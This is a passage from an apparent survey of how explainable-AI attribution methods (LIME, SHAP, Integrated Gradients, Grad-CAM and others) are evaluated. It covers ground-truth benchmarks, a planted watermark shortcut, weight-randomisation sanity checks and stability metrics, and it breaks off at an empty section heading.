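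Krishna and colleagues applied six common explainers, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to four real datasets of tables, text and images, and found that the explainers often disagreed. Bodria and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a photograph of an ice hockey game that the model labels "puck". LIME highlights the ice, XRAI (which scores regions using Integrated Gradients) and Grad-CAM++ highlight a player's stick, RISE highlights the player, and Grad-CAM highlights the spectators. Explanations from a single toolkit, such as DALEX, can also conflict. For one person in the adult data, DALEX's Shapley plot shows sex pushing the prediction towards a high income, while its other plot, which adds features in one fixed order, shows sex pushing it away.

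Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants mostly used rules of thumb. Some trusted a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, which selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

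## Tests in which the right explanation is known by construction

Disagreements between explainers would be easy to settle if someone knew the correct explanation. Researchers can create such cases by setting a model's weights by hand, generating the data a model learns from, or planting a feature in real data. They first have to decide what the explanation should be correct about.

### Two kinds of ground truth

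*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two notions of ground truth. One is the features responsible for the label, and the other is the features that influence the trained model's output, even if the model has learned something it shouldn't have. Suppose a lender's staff refused everyone without a job, and a model trained on their decisions learned to refuse everyone without a car, because mostly the same people lack both. The correct explanation of the labels is then the lack of a job, but the correct explanation of the model's output is the lack of a car.

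Faithfulness concerns only the model, so people who generate their own data and write the rule for its labels still need evidence that the model learned that rule. High accuracy is weak evidence when features are correlated. In the earlier example, the model would agree with the staff on 95 of the 100 past applicants while using the wrong feature.

### A feature that helps but predicts nothing

The two truths can differ even when a model is perfect. A suppressor variable has no statistical connection with the label but still improves predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can do better by adjusting each reading for the patient's age, although age alone does not predict who has the disease.

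Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = the same noise.

The label is the signal, x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone, so x₁ − x₂ recovers the label exactly. Suppose the signal and the noise are each −1 or 1, independently and with even odds. Someone who sees only x₁ knows the signal when x₁ is 2 or −2 but has to guess when it is 0, and so is right 75% of the time. Someone who sees only x₂ is right 50% of the time. Someone who sees both is always right. For example, if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the signal must be 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) links this to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become informative about each other once we know their common effect, here x₁.

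For the input (0, −1), the model's output is 1. Four ways of assigning credit give four different answers.

| Method | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, filling in a missing feature as if the features were independent | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, filling it in with values that occur alongside the known feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern (the covariance of each feature with the model's output) | 1 | 0 |

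Haufe and colleagues argue that x₂ should get no credit. They propose that a feature may have non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the label, and they list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that break this rule. Their argument is based on how people use explanations. A doctor who sees age marked as important may conclude that age predicts the disease. An auditor who sees a hiring model give weight to sex may conclude that it discriminates, when the model may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. Also, if the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same.

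The opposite answer is that x₂ deserves credit because the model's rule contains it. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, and removing it lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%. Retraining doesn't help, since no model can beat 75% with x₁ alone. Removal tests, including ROAR, therefore favour explainers that credit x₂. This is the right result if the aim is to describe the model, though Haufe and colleagues count it as a flaw in the tests.

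Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the method of filling in missing features should depend on the explanation's purpose. They recommend filling in features independently for a refused loan applicant, who wants to know about the lender's model. They recommend the conditional version, which fills in values that occur alongside the known ones, for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, who cares more about the biology. On data where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response, the conditional version found more of those genes.

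Their loan experiment is less informative. They set each applicant's features to the average, one at a time in order of Shapley value, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the independent version. But the model was linear in the log-odds, so a feature's independent Shapley value was βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average, so the independent version was bound to do well.

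The conditional version does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues either, because it gives x₂ half the credit in the table. Pattern does satisfy them here, but it can credit features the model ignores. If the lender's model uses only car ownership, Pattern gives 0.24 to having no car and 0.21 to having no job. Faithfulness, as defined at the start, requires credit for x₂ and none for the job, but the credit for x₂ is not evidence that x₂ predicts the label.

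The definition of importance also affects benchmark results. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular explainers did poorly when suppressors were present. It defined importance as statistical dependence on the label, so an explainer could get a low score for describing the model correctly.

### Models with hand-set weights

The most direct way to know what a model uses is to write its rule. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. Each network takes a molecule and detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. The atoms are the nodes of a graph and pass messages to their neighbours along the bonds. The message from atom i to atom j is

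mᵢⱼ = ReLU(xᵢW_from) ⊙ ReLU(xⱼW_to) ⊙ ReLU(eᵢⱼW_e),

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the atoms, eᵢⱼ describes the bond, ReLU sets negative values to zero and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A message is therefore non-zero only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all have the required type. Several such layers work like a logical circuit, and the output is positive if at least one atom ends up meeting every condition.

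Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than 5 million without it, and found no errors. Many of the molecules without the motif still shared at least half of its chemical fingerprint. These results make it unlikely that the networks rely on a shortcut, though they don't formally rule one out. Zero is also a natural baseline for an atom's features, because setting them to zero has the same effect as deleting the atom.

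An explainer should rank the motif's atoms above the others. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom ranks above a randomly chosen other atom, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Each network has two versions that differ in their final step: one takes the maximum over all atoms, and the other uses a formula that returns exactly 0 or 1 for every real molecule.

| Explainer | Mean AUROC, maximum | Mean AUROC, 0-or-1 output |
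|---|---|---|
| SHAP sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The plain gradient and Input × Gradient fail in the 0-or-1 version because the output is flat. This weakness led Sundararajan and colleagues to develop Integrated Gradients. In that version, Integrated Gradients explained every molecule perfectly for 11 of the 14 motifs, but made mistakes on about 15% of molecules for one of the others. These mistakes can occur because an atom outside the motif can affect the output along part of the path from the baseline to the real molecule, and the method adds up those effects.

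GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored 0.5 on 13 of the 14 motifs. PGExplainer scores a bond from the final-layer values of the two atoms it joins, and in these networks many motif atoms have a final value of zero, as irrelevant atoms do. Its failure therefore depends on how Matuszek and colleagues built the networks, which they showed by rebuilding the network for one motif in several ways. When one version spread the final signal to neighbouring atoms, PGExplainer, whose explanations had been near-perfect, gave ideal ones for only 5% of molecules. Another version passed redundant messages between neighbours, and the share of molecules that Integrated Gradients explained perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%, although the network still detected the same motif.

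Nauta and colleagues disagree with Dembinsky and colleagues about whether models with identical outputs should get identical explanations. Matuszek and colleagues score both versions against the same motif, so they side with Nauta and colleagues. Someone who wanted an explanation of the internal computation could reply that the redundant messages are part of that computation.

Even a fully known rule can still leave open which parts of the input count as the right explanation. If a molecule contains the motif twice, the ground truth includes both copies. But deleting either copy alone leaves the output unchanged, as with the two missed payments in the loan example. The gradient through a maximum reaches only one copy, so the gradient method scores lower, even though one copy is enough for the model to output "yes".

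Nearly all the explainers also passed a test on molecules without the motif, where no atom should stand out. An explainer that always returns zeros would pass it too, so this result is only weak evidence that GNNExplainer works.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank explanation methods. They show that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it happens in trained networks. The motifs also exclude rings, which are common in real molecules but hard for this kind of network to detect.

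### Synthetic data and a trained network

Other researchers train a network normally and control only the data. The best of these studies then measure what information the network uses.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) is a collection of 50,500 computer-drawn pictures of 50 invented bird species. The species differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Because software draws the birds, it can redraw one without its beak and show the background that the beak had hidden. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so such a bird is not unfamiliar to the network. The importance of part j is

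gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j).

This test removes parts without using a made-up baseline value or creating unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't assume that the network learned the intended parts. If the network ignores beaks, their measured importance is zero. But removing one part at a time can still miss the importance of parts that can substitute for each other.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to black-and-white silhouettes of birds, time series and tables. On the silhouettes, the order of the explainers depended on the metric. LIME came last of six on overlap with the true importance (0.29, where 1 is perfect) but first on ranking important pixels above randomly chosen ones (0.93, where 0.5 is chance). Integrated Gradients was joint first on overlap, with 0.38, but scored only 0.51 on ranking. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's high ranking score to its first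 step, which divides the picture into patches and so separates the bird from the background, a much easier task than finding which parts of the bird matter.

Each time series records the distance of a bird's outline from a central point. RISE had the best overlap with the ground truth, 0.52, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.007, perhaps because it treated up to 1,251 time steps as separate features. The classifier's F1-score was only 0.63, but this doesn't invalidate the ground truth, which comes from the classifier's own responses.

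For tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 on overlap, far ahead of LORE (0.78), Integrated Gradients (0.64), Kernel SHAP (0.60) and LIME (0.56). The definition of importance largely explains this. Each feature has values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its true importance is the change in the model's output when it drops by one step. That is almost exactly what a gradient measures. The label depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

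0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2).

At x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.1, x₁ contributes 0.5 to the sum and x₃ only 0.02. But the curve for x₁ is flat there, so lowering x₃ by one step changes the sum about 30 times as much as lowering x₁ by the same step. For a network that has learned this sum, x₃ is the more important feature by the benchmark's definition. Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline of zero, would rank x₁ higher and lose points, as it does in OpenXAI's test with logistic regression.

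*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) also takes the answer from the trained model. In its XAI-Bench software, the features follow a known distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian, so the software can calculate the likely value of a missing feature. Suppose two features each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. If one is 2 and the other is missing, the missing value is 1.8 on average, and filling in 0 instead would produce an unusual combination.

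XAI-Bench can calculate a model's Shapley values from the known data distribution, rather than an estimate of it, and then correlate them with an explainer's attributions. Users can choose between the independent and conditional versions of Shapley values. The comparison shows how well Kernel SHAP, for example, approximates Shapley values, but not whether they are the right target. The calculation covers every set of features, so it becomes impractical for datasets with many features. Liu and colleagues also describe how to imitate a real dataset with a synthetic one, but results on the synthetic dataset apply to the real one only if the imitation preserves the dependencies the model relies on.

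#### When the answer comes from the data

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested explainers on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as what colour a particular cube is. The program that generates each question also identifies the objects needed to answer it, and those objects' pixels are the ground truth. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each with one target object, and 100,000 complex ones that may involve counting or comparing objects. One metric is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target objects, and the other is the share of the top-ranked pixels that belong to them.

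Arras and colleagues infer that the network uses the right objects from its strong performance and a design that leaves few shortcuts. They do not test this by removing objects. Every picture has the same plain grey background and 3 to 10 objects in random places, often close together or overlapping. Different questions about one picture also have different answers, so an explainer that always highlights every object will do badly. The performance and design are good evidence that the network uses the right objects, but they don't show which pixels within those objects matter.

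Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use busier pictures, with circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape has the same mix of backgrounds, so the class cannot be predicted from the background, and the networks reach about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. A network may still need some background pixels, because a shape's edge is visible only by contrast with the pixels next to it, much as the model in the two-feature example needs x₂. An explanation that highlights the background is therefore not necessarily wrong about the network, although Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that it is definitely an error.

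Tabular benchmarks can have a similar problem. In *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), only 5 or 6 of 20 features affect the label, and the ground truth comes from the formula that generated the labels. Katakam scores only correctly classified cases, reasoning that a model may use other features when it is wrong, but it may also use them when it is right. On the two harder tasks, random label noise limited the networks to about 85% accuracy on new data, yet they fitted the training labels perfectly. They must have memorised some of the noise, and could have used the irrelevant features to do it.

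On one of these tasks, SHAP gave 41% of its attribution to irrelevant features, LIME 62% and Katakam's own method 24%. Katakam's method filters out directions in which the network's gradients vary little across the training data. If the network uses the irrelevant features, that filter would improve the score by hiding part of what the network does. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether a method finds the features that determine the labels than of whether it describes the network faithfully.

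### A watermark in real photographs

Synthetic pictures are much simpler than photographs. For a more realistic test, researchers can plant a shortcut in real data, such as a mark that appears mostly on images of one class. They know where the mark is, and can check whether the model depends on it by changing how often it appears with each class.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the explainer LRP to a classifier of horses and cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and many people took this as proof that explainers can expose shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Feature salience*, using three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and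 in the third it never appeared. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on all three, using AUROC to measure how well it separated dogs from cats.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally common | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
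| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the networks trained on images where the watermark appeared mostly on dogs performed worse once it no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had used it. Performance hardly changed for the networks trained on images where the watermark was equally common in each class.

Clark and colleagues then applied Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP to each test photograph, with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was high for all the networks whenever the watermark was present. If the explanations reflected the shortcut, it should have been much higher for the networks that had learned it. The watermark's presence accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, and whether it had indicated the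 class in training accounted for at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which ignores the network, produced similar maps.

The explanations may be right about some of the networks. Networks trained without watermarks still did worse when one appeared, falling from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85, so the watermark affected their outputs and an explanation should give it some weight. But the experiment undermines the inference that a network has learned a shortcut because its explanation highlights the watermark. The similar ratios are still a bad sign for faithfulness, because networks that relied on the watermark to very different degrees got almost the same explanations.

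The explainers also failed to show when the watermark's absence mattered. For the networks that had learned the shortcut, a missing watermark was evidence for "cat". But on photographs without it, the explainers gave the area where it would have been about average importance, and an attribution map has no obvious way to mark a missing feature.

Clark and colleagues think the explainers respond mainly to salience, or how much something stands out in the picture. In further tests, they changed the encoding so that bright areas had small values instead of large ones. The explainers then gave the watermark much less importance, even though the picture contained the same information. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero it tends to give small values little credit.

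These results carry over to natural images better than those from drawn birds, because the photographs are real and the training is ordinary. But they cover only one kind of mark, one pair of classes and five related explainers. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion, which work by altering the input, might do better. A less visible shortcut, such as a slight blur, might be harder to find if explainers mostly highlight what stands out.

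Clark and colleagues also knew which shortcut to look for. Someone who suspects a watermark can add or remove it and watch the model's output. The results in the table come from doing this, without any explainer. Explainers would be most useful for finding shortcuts nobody has thought of, which this experiment does not test directly. But the results suggest that an auditor with no particular shortcut in mind would see many highlighted objects and have no way of telling which were shortcuts.

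### Boxes and words marked by people

Many benchmarks use human annotations as ground truth because they are available for real data. In the pointing game, an explainer scores a point if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the object that people have marked. Arras and colleagues note that always choosing the centre of the image scores well, because photographers tend to put their subject there. Another common metric measures the overlap between the highlighted area and the marked region. If people have marked a whole cow, an explainer that highlights only the head loses points, even if the classifier uses only the head.

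A bigger problem is that annotators mark what they would use themselves, so the score measures plausibility, as with the husky classifier. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful explanation of the second mistake would highlight the grass, but an annotator could not have marked the sheep because there were none in the image.

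Researchers can use regions marked by people to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model if they first show that the model depends on those regions. Arras and colleagues come close to showing this with CLEVR-XAI by removing most of the other cues the model could use. With ordinary photographs, nobody can rule out that the model relies on the background, lighting or camera.

The equivalent for text is a rationale, the words that a person marks as evidence for a label. DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for ERASER, a text benchmark that includes human rationales. ERASER scores agreement with these rationales separately from the two removal metrics. If the newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting", its explanation could score very well on comprehensiveness but share no words with the human rationale.

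## Tests that randomise the model or slightly change the input

Two kinds of test don't require a known correct explanation, so they are easier to run than tests that do, which need specially built models or data. The first replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, which should change a good explanation. The second changes the input slightly, and a good explanation should stay much the same, at least when the model's output does.

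### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explainers that produce heatmaps of images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer until nothing learned was left. After each step they recomputed the heatmap for the same image and measured its similarity to the original heatmap. An explainer that returns nearly the same heatmap for the fully randomised network cannot be describing what the trained network learned.

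The plain gradient's maps changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. Both guided methods produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. After several blocks of the network had been randomised, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, and their absolute values still correlated strongly with those of the original maps. The correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Adebayo and colleagues trace this to the way Integrated Gradients multiplies the input by accumulated gradients. Suppose four pixels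 have brightness (0, 0, 1, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.6) for the trained network and (−0.7, 0.4, −0.5, 0.9) for the random one. The products are (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.9). Both maps highlight the same two pixels but with opposite signs, so a different pixel counts in favour of the output in each. Someone viewing a heatmap without signs would not notice that the network had changed.

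Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but by one of their measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

In a companion test that randomises the data, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two collections of small images, handwritten digits and clothes, and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised arbitrary answers and did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared their explanations with those of networks trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially. The Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept them as sensible.

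### Objections to the task, the measure and the order

A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, as a trained one does, and a faithful explainer would then highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this could explain Guided Backprop's failure. They built tasks that force a trained network to rely on a particular part of the image. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

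The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backprop always ignores the model. It doesn't show that the method is useful on ordinary photographs, where its maps may still look the same whatever the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that a carefully run test may be so easy that it can't separate one explainer from another.

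The similarity measure causes another problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, show that pure noise gets close to the best possible score. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches get 1 and unrelated ones get 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. An explainer that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the model's weights. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient methods for the same reason. Running an explainer twice on the unchanged network would show how much of the dissimilarity is random,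 but it would not expose noise that comes from the gradient itself, because that noise is the same each time.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because the lower layers keep working. If those layers do not respond to the grass in a picture, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful explanation should give the grass no importance before or after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights then combine them. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, can also preserve the output. In ResNet-34, which has them, randomising a single late layer left the scores for the 1,000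 classes strongly correlated with the original ones. The explanation hardly changed, which was appropriate because the scores were still so similar.

These objections could explain why Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP beat three gradient methods in a removal test on 1,000 photographs, even though Guided Backprop did worse than all three when the weights were randomised. But the removal test has its own bias. Binder and colleagues replaced whole patches with blurred ones, and Song and colleagues found that smoother maps tend to score better in removal tests. Because the two rankings conflict, at least one of them is a poor guide to faithfulness, but it is unclear which. Binder and colleagues would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check and stop using it to rank explainers that pass.

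### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test by averaging each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. This "smooth" version removes some of the noise that had helped gradient methods. Those methods did worse as a result, but the gaps between explainers narrowed only slightly, with the largest difference in SSIM falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains only a small part of the original ranking, or averaging 50 copies fails to remove most of the noise.

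The "efficient" version drops the comparison between maps. It measures the complexity ξ of an explanation for the trained network and for a fully random one, and calculates

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram that sorts the attribution values into 100 bins. If ξ rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to become more disordered when the network is randomised, so a higher score is better. An explainer that always returns noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about zero, which fixes the flaw in SSIM.

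But a histogram does not record where the values are. If the explanation changes from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 0), the most important pixel has moved to the other end of the image, but the score is still zero. In some settings, purely random attributions also ranked narrowly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP in the new ranking.

Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient methods on the efficient test, the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues also ran the original test from the bottom layer up. Every explainer's maps changed more and the differences between explainers shrank, but their ranking changed only slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after a single layer was randomised, whether they started from the top or the bottom. A network can therefore lose all its accuracy while much of its internal processing survives.

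### What a pass or a failure shows

All ten explainers that Hedström and colleagues tested gave explanations that changed to some degree when the weights did, so all ten pass the yes-or-no version of the test. Passing rules out little more than explainers that ignore the model, such as edge detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones its model uses, but an explainer that picked regions at random would also produce low similarity.

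A failure is a warning that needs checking. It counts against the explainer if the random weights really changed what the network responds to, if the task leads trained and random networks to rely on different parts of the input, and if the comparison kept any plus or minus signs that carry meaning. How much of the network is random also matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) lists correlations for one layer of 0.02 when randomisation ran from the top down, −0.18 when it ran from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer was random. The 0.92 may not count against the explainer, because a network with one random layer may still do most of what it did before.

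The test also requires access to the weights. An outside auditor without that access can still change an application slightly and see whether the explanation changes.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that explanations should be stable because one that holds only at a single exact point tells people little, and they can't use it to predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They measure stability with the local Lipschitz estimate, which Bodria and colleagues also use. It is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among inputs close to the original. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their explanations differ by 0.5, the ratio is 5. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compare only real records that lie close together.

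The ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input depends on the input's units. Suppose two applicants have incomes of 30 and 30.1, in thousands of pounds, the explanations are Shapley values, and the ratio is 5. In pounds, the incomes are 100 apart instead of 0.1. The Shapley values do not change, because they are in units of the model's output, so the ratio drops to 0.005. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the ratio unitless, but that is true only if everyone rescales the features in the same way first.

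The estimate of instability also depends on how long the researchers search for the maximum. The true maximum is unknown, and a longer search can only raise the estimate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most explainers but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. LIME still scored as the least stable on handwritten digits.

Some of LIME's instability comes from its random sampling rather than from changes in the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which LIME coloured the patches of an image differently from one run to the next. If the explanations from two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, then for two inputs 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input can be 50 from sampling alone. Fixing the random samples, or first measuring how much repeated runs differ, would separate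 this variation from a real response to the input.

LIME and SHAP were stable on a linear model of two features but unstable on a small neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that people could hardly tell it from the original. The network's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map was very different.

### Dividing by the change in the model

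A large change in an explanation is more worrying if the model's output barely changed. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore proposes three ratios with the percentage change in the explanation as the numerator. Relative input stability divides this by the change in the input, relative representation stability by the change in the model's internal values, and relative output stability by the change in its logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) explains that all three cover only altered inputs that get the same prediction as the original.

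If an attribution changes by 50% and the logit changes by 0.5, the relative output stability is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If the logit changes by only 0.01, the score is 50, which is much worse. Because this measure uses percentage changes, doubling every attribution does not double the score, whereas it did double Bodria and colleagues' stability scores. But percentages exaggerate changes in features that hardly matter, since an attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has grown by 900%.

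*From Movements to Metrics* divides by the change in the predicted probability instead of the logit. If a confident model's logit rises from 5 to 6, the probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.998, so the ratio is more than 200 times as large. Two papers can therefore report "relative output stability" for the same explainer and model but give numbers that aren't comparable. The local Lipschitz estimate and the three relative ratios were four of the six stability metrics in LATEC, where Klein and colleagues found that rankings often conflicted.

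### Stable but wrong

An explainer that gives every applicant the same explanation, whatever the model does, has a local Lipschitz estimate of zero, so it is perfectly stable. It would fail the parameter-randomisation test, because its explanation would also stay the same when the model's weights changed. An explainer that returns random noise passes the randomisation test but fails the stability test. Running both tests therefore rules out these two most obvious cases, but an explainer can pass both without explaining anything about the model. For example, it could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and return the same random attributions for every input. These attributions would be perfectly stable across inputs and would change completely with the weights.

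Faithful explanations can also be unstable. Suppose a refusal score equals the more serious of two payment problems, a and b, each rated from 0 to 1. For an applicant with a = 0.51 and b = 0.50, only a determines the score, so the gradient is (1, 0). For one with a = 0.50 and b = 0.51, it is (0, 1). Both explanations are correct, but the inputs are about 0.014 apart and the explanations about 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. Relative output stability does not help here, because it penalises a change in explanation most when the output stays the same, and the score is 0.51 both times.

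Smoothing can also make explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME, the Lipschitz constant is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise added to the input. Doubling the noise halves this limit, but the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider area. This may suit someone who wants the general pattern, though the explanation is less accurate about the applicant in question.

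*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explainers on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the correct explanation can be derived from the model itself. LIME was the most accurate explainer but also the least stable, so anyone choosing by stability would have rejected it. SHAP was the most stable by the local Lipschitz measure, and LPI was the most stable by two other measures.

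A less strict definition might be better. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one that requires an explanation to change little when *unimportant* features change slightly. This would allow the explanation to switch between the two payment problems. But someone has to know which features are unimportant before testing the explainer that is supposed to identify them.

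Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves doubt that an explanation should always be more stable than the model. Someone debugging a model wants to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon may want only the features that matter consistently. However, an explanation that leaves out the erratic behaviour is less faithful to the model.

### Stability belongs to a model and an explainer together

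An explanation may be unstable because of the model it explains. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) derive robustness guarantees for SHAP, RISE and a third explainer, and these guarantees get stronger as the model gets smoother. An explainer's stability score therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was tested.

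Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue conversely that a claim about a model's stability means little without the name of the explainer. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and all three ended with an AUC above 0.99. They compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the final stage of training, on 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times. The table gives the average overlap between the highlighted areas, where 1 means identical.

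| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks change places, although Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal. The change is still striking because both explainers are related to Grad-CAM, and it supports Elangovan and Ting's advice that regulators should require developers to name the explainer behind any claim of stability.

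"Stability" has an unusual meaning here, because the weights changed while the inputs stayed the same. In the randomisation test, which also changes the weights, a large change in the explanation counts as good. Fine-tuning also improved the networks, raising their AUC from about 0.97. If a network learned to use different parts of the X-ray, a faithful heatmap should have changed too. The overlap scores cannot distinguish such a change from one caused by an unstable explanation method.

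### Models that are equally accurate

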